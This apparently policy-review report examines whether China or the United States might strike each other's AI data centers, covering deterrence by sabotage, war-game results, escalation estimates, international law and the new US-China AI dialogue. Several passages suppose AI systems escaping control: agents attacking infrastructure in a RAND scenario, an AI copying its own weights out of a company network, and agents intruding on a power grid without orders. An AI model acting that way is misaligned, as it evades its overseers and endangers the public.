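Power shortages, slow permits and local opposition may push more American AI computing overseas. In May 2025, President Trump announced agreements to build frontier data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. A Brookings paper that lays out questions for a longer study funded by Google's charitable arm argues that whether to build abroad should depend on each site's work and host country. Data centers that answer users' questions can respond faster when they are near those users, but training doesn't need to be near anyone, so response time is not a reason to put it abroad.

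No agreement with a host country can guarantee that its data centers will survive a war, and Brookings also considers dangers other than physical attack. Foreign spies might find it easier to steal model weights abroad, and the host government could use its laws to demand data or change how a site operates. If a large share of American AI came to depend on the host, its government could also use that dependence as leverage in a diplomatic dispute. Washington might end up promising to defend the host in order to protect the computers, much as the world's reliance on Taiwanese chips has increased the American interest in defending Taiwan.

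Vogt and Kollars consider two places outside the United States and China where a conflict between them could threaten AI sites. Taiwan is building data centers in the south of the island, away from the ports and the capital that most invasion scenarios focus on, and China might want to seize them intact. In Johor, Malaysia, American and Chinese companies are building data centers near one another. Vogt and Kollars find it hard to imagine China attacking Malaysia, but think it might press the Malaysian government to shut American companies out. That could cut an American developer off from its chips as effectively as bombing, with a much lower risk of war.

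Sites abroad also give an attacker an option short of striking its rival's home territory, as Iran's strikes in the Gulf showed. A government that would not dare to bomb Virginia might consider bombing an American data center in a smaller country, especially if it expected Washington to treat that as a less serious attack.

### Whether protection makes war less likely

Frelinger and Mueller make the strongest case for protecting AI sites in their AGI Rideout strategy. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. During the Cold War, the superpowers put missiles in submarines and hardened silos so that neither side could hope to win by striking first. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States likewise to make its AI industry more resilient, and to develop defenses against the new weapons that AI might give its enemies. The strategy is meant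 to avoid disaster however the AI race goes and to keep as many choices open as possible for later leaders, not to win the race or slow it.

MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues' theory of deterrence by sabotage, however, offers a reason not to harden data centers, because the deterrence works only while they remain vulnerable. If one country buried its data centers and secured its networks, its rival might have to choose between accepting defeat and starting a much larger war.

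A difference between nuclear weapons and data centers helps explain the disagreement. A missile that survives an attack deters further attacks without growing more powerful, while a data center that survives continues the work that frightened the rival. Hardening American data centers would therefore not reassure China unless it believed it could live with what they produced. Frelinger and Mueller partly meet this objection for the United States by calling for defenses against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. China would need similar confidence in its own defenses, or credible promises of American restraint. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by RAND's Michael Mazarr, includes such assurances alongside resilience.

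Delaney's advice depends on whether the goal is for rivals to be able to stop each other or for the United States to race ahead. For the first goal, Delaney recommends building at remote sites, preparing contingency plans for halting a rival's program, and avoiding the highest level of computer security, so that foreign governments can see what is happening and use cyberattacks instead of bombs. For the second, Delaney recommends hardened sites, dispersed training, promises not to crush China, and threats of severe retaliation for sabotage. The choice between these goals depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely developers are to make superintelligence safe without a delay, and how one feels about sharing the future with China.

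The advice to leave computer security imperfect is hard to accept even as a way to prevent strikes, because weaker security would also make the model easier to steal, and a theft might itself lead to a strike.

The argument that hardening removes a check also applies more to China than to the United States. China has so little conventional reach into the United States that burying American data centers would mostly protect them from an attack China could barely carry out today. The United States has a real but limited ability to strike Chinese sites, so hardening those sites would take away more. Conventional weapons are therefore less able to check the United States, even though its companies are ahead and Beijing would see it as the country that most needs checking.

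## Exercises and simulations of an AI crisis

In a tabletop exercise, people play the leaders in a fictional crisis. They argue about what to do and choose a response, and a facilitator decides what happens next. In a written scenario, the writer decides what every character does, and in a formal game model, each outcome has a fixed value. CNAS has recommended a tabletop exercise on stopping China from reaching AGI. Players in other exercises have faced related choices, and some attacked a rival's AI program.

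### Attacks on the leader in Intelligence Rising

Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge developed Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which four teams play two governments and two technology companies. Every team wants to build "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. On each turn, a team divides its research effort among technologies and takes up to two other actions of any kind, such as proposing a treaty or launching an attack. Teams choose at the same time and can keep their choices secret. The facilitator works out the results partly from each team's budget and its scores for soft, hard and cyber power. If a team builds the most advanced AI, a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe.

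*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) reviews 43 games from September 2020 to July 2024. In "quite a few" of them, the side that was behind attacked to keep the leader from finishing. The attacker was usually a government working with a company from its own country. In one example, China and Tencent learn that Alphabet is close to developing the most advanced AI and launch a cyber operation to stop the work, or to steal the result if they cannot stop it.

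Physical attacks could follow when the leading companies neglected safety, because the other government either cared more about safety or feared for its own security. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the same two motives to lead to sabotage. China was more likely to attack this way, particularly when two American companies were racing each other.

Theft of model weights or secret methods was one of the most common events in all the games. However, the attacks described above were preventive, meant to stop a rival's progress rather than to retaliate for a theft.

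The rules may have encouraged these attacks. Each team has conditions for winning and the game has a last turn, so a team that is about to lose gains nothing by waiting and never has to live through the war it starts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that hasty agreements near the end often broke down into cyber or military conflict in the closing minutes. Real leaders don't know when the contest will end, but one who was sure that a rival's AI would bring permanent dominance might reason much like a player in the final minutes.

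Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. In Intelligence Rising, the attacker is typically the side without the AI. But the game is hard to compare with their view, because teams often complete the most advanced AI only on the final turn, which leaves little chance to fight over a monopoly afterwards. Several teams often complete it on the same turn, so when a team attacked to prevent a monopoly, one may not have formed even without the attack.

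"Quite a few" comes from the recollection of the three people who ran the games, not from a count. They had filled in a standard form for only 17 of the 43 games and had written reports to clients on about a quarter of them. They had also helped design the game, and they decided the results of the players' actions. They say that running it has made them much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI, and that they now think an agreement protecting the autonomy of both democratic and nondemocratic governments is critical. Patell and Guest reached a similar view when they asked how the United States could promise not to threaten its rivals' survival.

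### A missile strike in an AI Futures game

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, runs its own tabletop game in which one player acts as the AI. Steven Adler describes playing that role in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. He rolled dice to determine the AI's goals, and each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which the AI became more capable. He notes that a real superintelligence could probably make better plans than he did.

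No one taking part in a game is a superintelligence, so a game cannot show whether a superintelligence could find hidden submarines or stop a missile attack. The person running the game has to decide whether it could, usually within minutes. A player in another session complained that its results depended too much on quick decisions like these.

One player has published an account of two versions of the game. In the first, the American government was unusually competent and unusually worried about AI. It proposed an international pause, China accepted, and the humans won easily. In the second, China had the competent and worried government, and it would accept neither human extinction nor American dominance. The AIs won that version easily because China had less compute and less influence abroad, and had nothing to offer a United States that was ahead and unwilling to stop.

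In the second game, non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centers that held much of the world's compute. The player does not say who fired them or why. The strikes made Taiwan more important, because each month of its chip production now added a larger share to the world's remaining compute. To use invented figures, if the world has 100 units of compute and Taiwan makes five more each month, a month of production adds 5 percent. If missiles destroy 80 of the 100 units, it adds 25 percent to what is left. A strike on data centers could therefore give both sides a stronger reason to fight over Taiwan.

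Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, thought China could have played more aggressively. That could mean pressing harder for an early deal, as another participant in the same game suggested, rather than firing more missiles. The game began only about nine months before superintelligence, so China had little time for either.

This is the closest any of these games comes to the strike strategists discuss, but it happened once, in one game. A different dice roll could have given the AI different goals, and other players might never have fired.

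### Two Moonshots

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future. The players hear a briefing, discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have prepared, and recommend one to the president. In a second turn, they learn how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse.

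In the fall of 2025, RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play, which at two hours per player is about 13 or 14 players per run. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now says it has run hundreds of simulations. Girven writes that the goal is preparedness rather than prediction, and RAND's reports accordingly focus on what the players needed to know and what they wished they had ready.

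*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players first learn from American intelligence that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claims to have passed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for direct government support.

The players' recommendations depended on what they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players who worried mainly about falling behind China wanted to counter its progress or speed up American work. Those who worried mainly about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

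The players often recommended aggressive policies that were not military, such as investment and looser energy regulation, and they looked for ways to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They also considered options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. The exercise is therefore good evidence that belief in a first-mover advantage makes people accept more risk, but it does not show that they would accept the risk of bombing China.

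The wish to bypass normal procedures matters even if nobody proposes a strike, because those procedures let skeptical officials object. The players had to judge two technical claims they could not check, one implied by China's timetable and the other made by the American company. A company that wants government money has a reason to exaggerate, and an intelligence service may mistake what a rival hopes to achieve for what it is likely to achieve. The players wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would give a lasting advantage. Without that ability, a president might make an aggressive decision based on a company's press release and an optimistic Chinese deadline.

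### A guilty party who may not be China

The report *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. A huge cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the power and water systems, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. At first nobody knows who is responsible. The players' options include shutting down digital systems and taking military action against any state that seems to be behind the attack. A week later in the scenario, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

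In every run, the players first asked who was behind the attack, because the best response to one culprit ruled out the best response to another. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move before China could act elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks quickly. A government that had blamed China and mobilized in the first week would have started the second week in a confrontation with the country whose help it most needed.

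A government that has lost a model could face the same problem. If an AI copied its own weights out of the company's network, the first signs might look like foreign espionage. The players identified some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised. These measures would also suit a government still investigating a theft.

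The players said, however, that if they did not know whether more attacks were coming, they would favor a more forceful response and put more effort into prevention, even if this caused disruption.

### Members of Congress and European officials

On July 21, 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) held an exercise with members of the House committees on homeland security and on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The lawmakers played Washington and an AI agent played Beijing, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*. The exercise took place five weeks before the CNAS report appeared, so it was not a response to that report's recommendation.

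Defense One (2026) describes a scenario that begins with a Chinese military exercise around Taiwan in the summer of 2027. Officials cannot tell whether China is applying pressure, imposing an undeclared blockade, or preparing to invade. Intelligence analysts then suspect Chinese hackers of attacking the ports, railways and airports that American forces would need. Some of the attacks do immediate damage, and others seem designed to keep access for later. AI is a hacking tool here, in a familiar kind of crisis, whereas a strike on data centers to stop a breakthrough would respond to a much less familiar threat.

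RAND's method also works with players outside the United States. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, so the exercises did not address bombing a rival. But an attack on American or Chinese data centers would affect European governments too, and the same format could test how they would respond.

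### What the players' choices can show

The table compares the exercises that involved China or a possible Chinese attack.

| Exercise | Players | Who played China | How force came up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43 games, usually 8 to 12 players | A team of players | The side that was behind sometimes attacked |
| AI Futures games | Accounts of individual games | Players | Missiles destroyed data centers in one game |
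| Two Moonshots | Six runs, designed for 10 to 16 players each | Nobody | Players weighed steps that could make a crisis more dangerous |
| Robot Insurgency | Four runs, 50 players | Nobody | Players considered military action if China was guilty |
| Red Kraken | One event with members of Congress | An AI agent | The scenario started with a possible blockade or invasion |

The number of groups matters more than the number of people, because members of a group influence one another and make a joint recommendation. Suppose none of six groups recommended a strike. Even in a random sample of possible future governments, a true rate of 39 percent would produce that result about one time in 20 (0.61^6 ≈ 0.05). With 43 groups, the equivalent rate would be about 7 percent. RAND's Viral Uplift scenario, which concerns an AI-designed virus, had 119 participants across ten runs, so it counts as only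 ten groups (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026).

The groups were not random samples either. In Robot Insurgency, 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts. In at least 25 of the Intelligence Rising games, most of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. People like these may take a warning about superintelligence more seriously than a president would, but they may also know more about how uncertain such a warning is.

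A survey experiment could reach thousands of people and randomly vary one detail, such as whether the rival had stolen a model or was about to finish one. It would show much better than a game which details increase support for a strike. But respondents do not argue with colleagues or receive new information, and, like players, they do not suffer the consequences of a war.

Some players may attack because nobody will die, while others may hold back because they do not want to look reckless in front of their colleagues, so the lack of real consequences does not necessarily make players too warlike. A bigger problem is that nobody plays China in RAND's exercises, so the players can recommend an aggressive step and never find out how Beijing would respond. Intelligence Rising does have a Chinese team, but 21 of its 43 games took place in Britain, eight were online and none of the rest were in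 China, so the players were probably mostly Westerners guessing what Chinese leaders would do.

In both Two Moonshots and Intelligence Rising, games with different rules and players, people took more risks when they thought the first to reach advanced AI would gain a decisive advantage. The two results are not fully independent, because the rules of Intelligence Rising reward winning the race. In Two Moonshots, however, players were free to dispute whether the winner would gain such an advantage, and some did. This supports Burdette and Demelash's view that leaders' beliefs about the coming shift in power matter a great deal.

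Agreements also seemed to need time in these games. In Intelligence Rising, the best outcomes came from years of building trust followed by treaties with strict verification, while negotiations near the end usually failed. In the AI Futures game that began nine months before superintelligence, even a Chinese government that badly wanted a deal could not get one. The American government got one in the other version, so the chance of a deal also depends on which country asks.

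## Analysts' judgments of escalation

A government that lost data centers to a foreign attack could accept the loss, bargain, retaliate in a limited way or go to war. No great power has bombed another's AI sites, so analysts reason from military geography, deterrence theory and their sense of how leaders behave. Burdette and Demelash consider a war over AGI improbable, but others are more worried. Most of these analysts discuss sabotage in general, so their judgments are hard to apply to bombing alone.

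### Paths to a wider war

The most direct response would be to bomb the attacker's data centers, as Ukraine did when it hit Yandex's sites in Russia. An exchange between China and the United States would be less even, because China's conventional missiles can reach few American data centers. If the United States struck first, China would probably have to respond in another way, such as a large cyberattack, a strike on American-owned data centers in another country, or an attack on American forces in Asia. Bombing a site in another country would bring in a government that had stayed out of the dispute. Attacking American forces would start the kind of war that both militaries already prepare for.

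Chinese commanders would have a military reason to target American forces. The ships and aircraft that attacked China could return the next day, so commanders would want to destroy them before then, and perhaps also the bases in Japan and Guam that support them. The fighting could then spread to Taiwan, whose chip plants became more valuable in an AI Futures game after missiles had destroyed data centers. The fighting could also start over Taiwan. Delaney observes that if China and the United States were already at war there, attacks on American soil to damage AI would seem less outlandish. A strike on data centers may therefore be more likely to happen during a war over Taiwan than to cause one.

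Leaders could use nuclear weapons because they mistook a conventional missile for a nuclear one, but they could also do so deliberately. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and they think a missile strike on a data center would probably be even riskier. An American president would have little reason to use nuclear weapons over a few buildings, but a Chinese planner could not be certain of that. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first. It would be most likely to break that promise if an American attack also seemed to threaten its nuclear forces.

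A strike that damages military systems could look like the start of a larger attack. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is closely linked to economic and military power, so the victim may see an attack as more serious than the attacker intended. Suppose a building that trains models also processes satellite images for the air force. If a strike disables it, generals may think the enemy is blinding them before a larger attack, and may want to use weapons they fear losing. The attacker might not know that the air force used the building. The danger is smaller where armed forces keep their warning and command systems in separate buildings.

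Leaders are hardest to deter when they expect to lose everything anyway. If Chinese leaders felt certain that American superintelligence would end their rule, and thought a war would give them a one in five chance of preventing it, even a terrible war might look better to them than waiting. Hendrycks and Khoja think countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war once they lost hope of disrupting their rivals or stealing the rivals' best models. The victim of a strike could reason the same way. If American bombs destroyed much of China's computing power, Chinese leaders might conclude that the United States was making its bid for dominance and that their position would only get worse.

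Escalation by these paths is not inevitable, even between nuclear powers. In May 2025 India and Pakistan attacked each other's territory, including air bases, with missiles, drones and aircraft for four days, and then agreed to stop. But neither thought the other was about to become permanently dominant. Fighting over AI would be harder to end if the victim still wanted the capability and the attacker still feared it.

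### Delaney's 25 percent

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), has put numbers on part of this problem. Delaney assumes that the United States leads in AI and China considers sabotage, and divides MAIM into three premises:

- **China expects to lose nearly all its power** if the United States alone develops superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party falls or China stops being a great power (about 70 percent).
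- **China then attacks** American AI development and delays it by at least six months (about 60 percent, if the first premise holds).
- **The United States then backs down** rather than risk a third world war (about 60 percent, if the first two hold).

The figures multiply to about 25 percent, Delaney's estimate of the chance that threats or acts of sabotage will slow American AI development by at least six months.

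Each figure reflects arguments on both sides. China's leaders watch American AI closely and could expect a small American lead to grow once AI automates research, but they may find talk of total dominance too futuristic. Dozens of Chinese nuclear warheads might survive anything an early superintelligence could do. China's leaders would distrust American promises enough to take large risks, but they would also fear retaliation and might hope to catch up instead. American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance, and China would probably accept limits on its own AI in return. But hawks in Washington could call a deal submission, or assume that China was bluffing because many of its past "final warnings" came to nothing.

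The 25 percent is the probability of an outcome in which the United States gives way, not the probability of war. War seems more likely if China attacks and the United States refuses to back down, which has a probability of about 17 percent on the same figures (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). The probability of war could be lower than that, because the United States might refuse by rebuilding underground rather than by using force. It could also be higher, because war could follow an attack that caused too short a delay to satisfy the second premise.

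A single probability for sabotage can cover many kinds of attack, so it should not be read as the probability of bombing. Delaney's list of possible attacks runs from cyberattacks on training runs, through covert sabotage and the assassination of researchers, to missile strikes and nuclear explosions, with each step much less likely than the milder ones before it. One reader who commented on the review guessed that the chance of milder sabotage was 95 percent and the chance of direct strikes only about 20 percent.

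The 25 percent is best read as the chance that China attacks effectively and the United States then gives in. The chance of a six-month delay is higher, because the second premise already requires that delay and the first two premises alone imply a 42 percent chance of it, whether or not the United States backs down afterwards. The 25 percent also leaves out the case in which a Chinese threat makes the United States slow down before any attack, since the second premise would then be false even though MAIM had worked.

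Delaney multiplies the figures, assuming that the premises are largely independent. If each figure is the probability of a premise given that the earlier ones hold, multiplication is correct even without independence, because the figures already account for any connection between the premises. But people find such conditional probabilities hard to estimate. If 70, 60 and 60 percent were separate estimates for each premise alone, the chance that all three hold could be anything from zero to 60 percent.

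Delaney mentions that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate, so the two probabilities are connected. Suppose American leaders are equally likely to be cautious or combative, and China can tell which. China attacks cautious leaders 80 percent of the time, and they back down 90 percent of the time. It attacks combative leaders 40 percent of the time, and they back down 30 percent of the time. Across the two types of leader, both averages are still 60 percent, but China now mostly attacks leaders who will back down. With the first premise at 70 percent, the chance that China attacks and the United States backs down rises from 25 to 29 percent, and the chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down falls from 17 to 13 percent. Most of that improvement would disappear if China misjudged the leaders it faced.

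### Red lines and ambiguity

To deter a rival, a state has to make clear what the rival must not do. Wildeford and Delaney think no line in AI development is as clear as the launch of a nuclear missile. The leading country could exploit this by advancing in small steps, a tactic known as salami slicing. MIRI's Abecassis adds that even a clear line would help little if it came too late. A company whose AI writes software by itself may be very close to having AI that can build a weapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. A rival that waited for the final step would need near-perfect intelligence and would have to respond almost immediately.

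Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does have a line, at an intelligence recursion (AI developing better AI without human help). They compare vague threats to laws, which can constrain people even when they use words like "reasonable". If talks fail to make the line clear, they argue, a state can use a first, mild act of sabotage to show its rival that it has crossed one. They concede that a threshold as empty as "AGI" would not influence anyone.

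Delaney gives a good example in favor of ambiguity. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that NATO would never shoot. However, both sides can see when an aircraft crosses a border, while they may not be able to see when an AI project crosses a red line.

Using sabotage to send a message also conflicts with Hendrycks and Khoja's claim, in the same reply, that MAIM works even if nobody can identify the saboteur. Anonymous sabotage can slow a project down, but the owner cannot learn from it which rule they broke or which country wants them to stop. They might even mistake it for a technical fault. A state that wants its rival to understand the warning has to reveal itself, and so risk retaliation.

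### Whether the threats are believable

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticized MAIM about a week after Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed it. They think the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Michael Mazarr restates this argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Hundreds may be too many, since the estimate from the compute-denial model is several dozen for a serious attack, but China couldn't currently hit even that many in the United States with conventional weapons.

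The RAND researchers also doubt that a believable threat would deter anyone. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state loses about as much by halting its AI program as by having a rival destroy it. Racing offers some chance of success, so a determined state might as well try. This objection is strong when the threat is purely digital sabotage of a single project, but weaker when the threat is bombing, which would also kill people and destroy computing power that the country could have kept for ordinary business under an agreement.

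Abecassis argues that sabotage has limited effects. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. In the tabletop games Abecassis has seen, the two sides often sabotaged each other, but this slowed AI development without stopping it. A rival that hopes to win permanent dominance may not care much about a delay, so a state that wanted to deter it would have to threaten more, perhaps the rival's economy or armed forces. Deterrence theorists call this punishment, as opposed to denial, and often consider it more likely to cause escalation.

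Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States could promise massive retaliation for any attack on its AI, and China would then have to decide whether to carry out its own threat. If each government believed the other would back down, their threats could lead to the war they were meant to prevent.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. Besides making the rival pay for protection, threats might persuade it to choose less dangerous research methods. Escalating gradually would also let a state show its resolve before anyone considered missiles. This is a reasonable defense of limited sabotage, but it is more modest than the original claim and does little to justify the most extreme steps, since a leader who had tried everything else would still have to choose between bombing and giving up.

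### Reasons to strike early

The RAND researchers worry most about timing. If one country reached superintelligence before its rival attacked, it might be able to block the attack. The rival would therefore have to strike before the breakthrough, on incomplete evidence, and both countries would know this. The researchers expect a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other with near paranoia.

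Hendrycks and Khoja believe that gradual escalation would reduce this danger, but it takes time. Suppose a government allows six weeks for each of four steps: confirming its spies' reports, trying covert sabotage, trying open cyberattacks, and waiting for the rival to respond to a final warning. It would have to begin about six months before the breakthrough to keep bombing as a last resort. If it saw the breakthrough coming only two months ahead, it would have to skip steps or give up the option of bombing. Gradual escalation is therefore safest when AI progress is slow, but a government has the least reason to escalate then.

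Wildeford and Delaney compare sabotage of AI with seven features that, in their view, made nuclear deterrence work.

| Feature | Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear line | A missile launch | No single step stands out |
| Visibility | Satellites and radar see the attack coming | Rivals can hide projects or misjudge them |
| A known attacker | Usually obvious | Possibly impossible to identify |
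| Surviving means of retaliation | Very likely | Unclear |
| Effective retaliation | Very likely | Sabotage may fail, or the owner may rebuild |
| Control of the weapon | Hard to lose | AI might escape control |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know the rules | Few officials have thought about it |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they never meant the comparison with nuclear deterrence to be exact. Nuclear deterrence works through retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM works by disrupting a project before it succeeds, so it does not need a secure means of striking back. This answers several entries in the table but gives up much of the historical support for MAIM. Mazarr argues that the nuclear peace rested on neither side being able to gain by attacking first, while MAIM makes attacking first the normal way to enforce the rules.

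Hendrycks and Khoja instead compare MAIM to what they described in September 2025 as ongoing American action against Iran's nuclear program. Five months later, the United States and Israel began a much larger war against Iran. The example shows that a state may use force to stop a program it fears, but it is weak evidence that the result will be stable, even when the target has no nuclear weapons.

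### Whether the law allows a strike

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. The main exceptions are self-defense, which Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs", and force that the Security Council has authorized. China and the United States can each veto a Council resolution, so if either bombed the other's data centers, it would almost certainly have to claim self-defense.

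Stealing a model is not an armed attack. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks. The United States claims a right of self-defense against any unlawful use of force, but copying a file is hard to describe as force. The victim state could expel diplomats, impose sanctions or prosecute the thieves. If it bombed the rival months later to deter another theft, most lawyers would call that an armed reprisal, which the UN Charter forbids.

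Fear of a rival's breakthrough is a slightly better argument for a strike, because many governments accept the use of force against an imminent attack. The classic test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, a ship that British forces destroyed in American waters in 1837. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defense must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation." A training run that might give a rival a decisive advantage in several months does not meet that test. Under the 1986 judgment, no general rule limits a country's weapons unless that country has accepted the limit. Without a treaty, building superintelligence would probably be lawful even if other countries found it frightening.

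The RAND researchers had called threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description better fits a bid for total dominance. They think other states could treat such a bid as an act of war and defend themselves against it, and they expect opinion to move that way as officials come to understand the danger. The United States tried to broaden the law of self-defense in 2002, when it argued that the idea of an imminent threat should adapt to modern weapons. A UN panel replied in 2004 that a state worried about a more distant threat should take its evidence to the Security Council. China said in 2005 that nobody should amend or reinterpret Article 51, so a preventive Chinese strike would contradict its stated position.

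Article 2(4) covers threats as well as attacks, so a government that publicly promised to bomb any dangerous AI project might break the law even if it never attacked. This makes MAIM legally awkward, because a threat can deter rivals only if they know about it.

A strike on a rival's AI data centers would almost certainly count as an armed attack, so the victim could legally use necessary and proportionate force to stop it and prevent another. If an American president bombed China over a stolen model, China would gain a legal right to use force that the theft had not given the United States.

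Who struck first would also affect allies. NATO members promise to help one another after an armed attack in Europe or North America. A Chinese strike on Virginia would qualify, but one on Hawaii or Guam would not. Japan and the United States promise to act together against an attack on territory that Japan governs, including the American bases there. If the United States attacked China first, its allies could argue that China was defending itself and they had no duty to help. A country that lent its bases for the attack could share the blame and become a target. North Korea promised in a 1961 treaty to aid China if anyone attacks it.

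International law probably would not stop a leader who expected their country to be permanently subjugated. The Security Council condemned Israel's attack on Osirak, but it could not condemn this attack because both rivals hold vetoes. The law would have more influence on which governments joined the war and which refused to let American aircraft take off from their territory.

### What Chinese experts seem to believe

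Delaney's 70 percent depends on how Chinese leaders see superintelligence, and the accounts available in the West suggest a lower figure for now. Mazarr writes that, by most reports on Chinese official thinking, the country's experts do not think a moment of profound strategic disadvantage is approaching. They see the competition as gradual, consider using AI as important as having the best model, and expect open models to win China influence abroad. Delaney writes that influential people in China appear more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

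One reader of Delaney's review suggests that China's technology companies may help keep its leaders calm, because executives can always tell the Communist Party that their firms are only a little behind. If the first premise had a probability of 30 percent, Delaney's total would fall to about 11 percent.

These summaries by outsiders do not show what Xi Jinping or his military planners think. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the stakes as American ones. Mazarr warns that Chinese opinion could change if a single, obvious threshold appeared on the way to superintelligence. Chinese skepticism makes a strike less likely today, but because of it, leaders could also become alarmed late and suddenly, with little time for milder measures.

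### The crisis channel since September

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to China's Commerce Ministry (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026). After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a separate channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the two official texts are nearly the same, except that the White House writes "SI", for superintelligence, where Beijing writes "AI".

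Progress since then has been slow. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as one the two countries were establishing, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He said it would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, and that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

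Trump and Xi met again on November 19 for about an hour in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the meeting as friendly despite continued arguments over chips. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was working.

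Nobody has publicly defined an "incident" either. In *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, published in The Straits Times, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model would count as one and who would answer the line on each side. So far the US Treasury and China's Commerce Ministry have been the most visible participants. Their officials could pass on a warning about a faulty AI system but would be poorly placed to explain a missile launch.

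The companies that would first notice an incident may not tell their governments. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report security incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main federal testing center has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has far more power over its companies but divides the work among several agencies.

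The channel could be most useful after an accident. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid without orders, Washington would need a quick way to tell Beijing that no one had ordered the intrusion. Christopher LaRoche, quoted by The Straits Times from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, says it is unclear how either government would now convince the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A working channel, along with technical evidence to support officials' statements, could prevent retaliation.

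A hotline would do much less to stop a deliberate strike. An attacker who wanted surprise would not call first, and the victim would have little reason to believe a promise not to attack again. The other side might not answer. China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.
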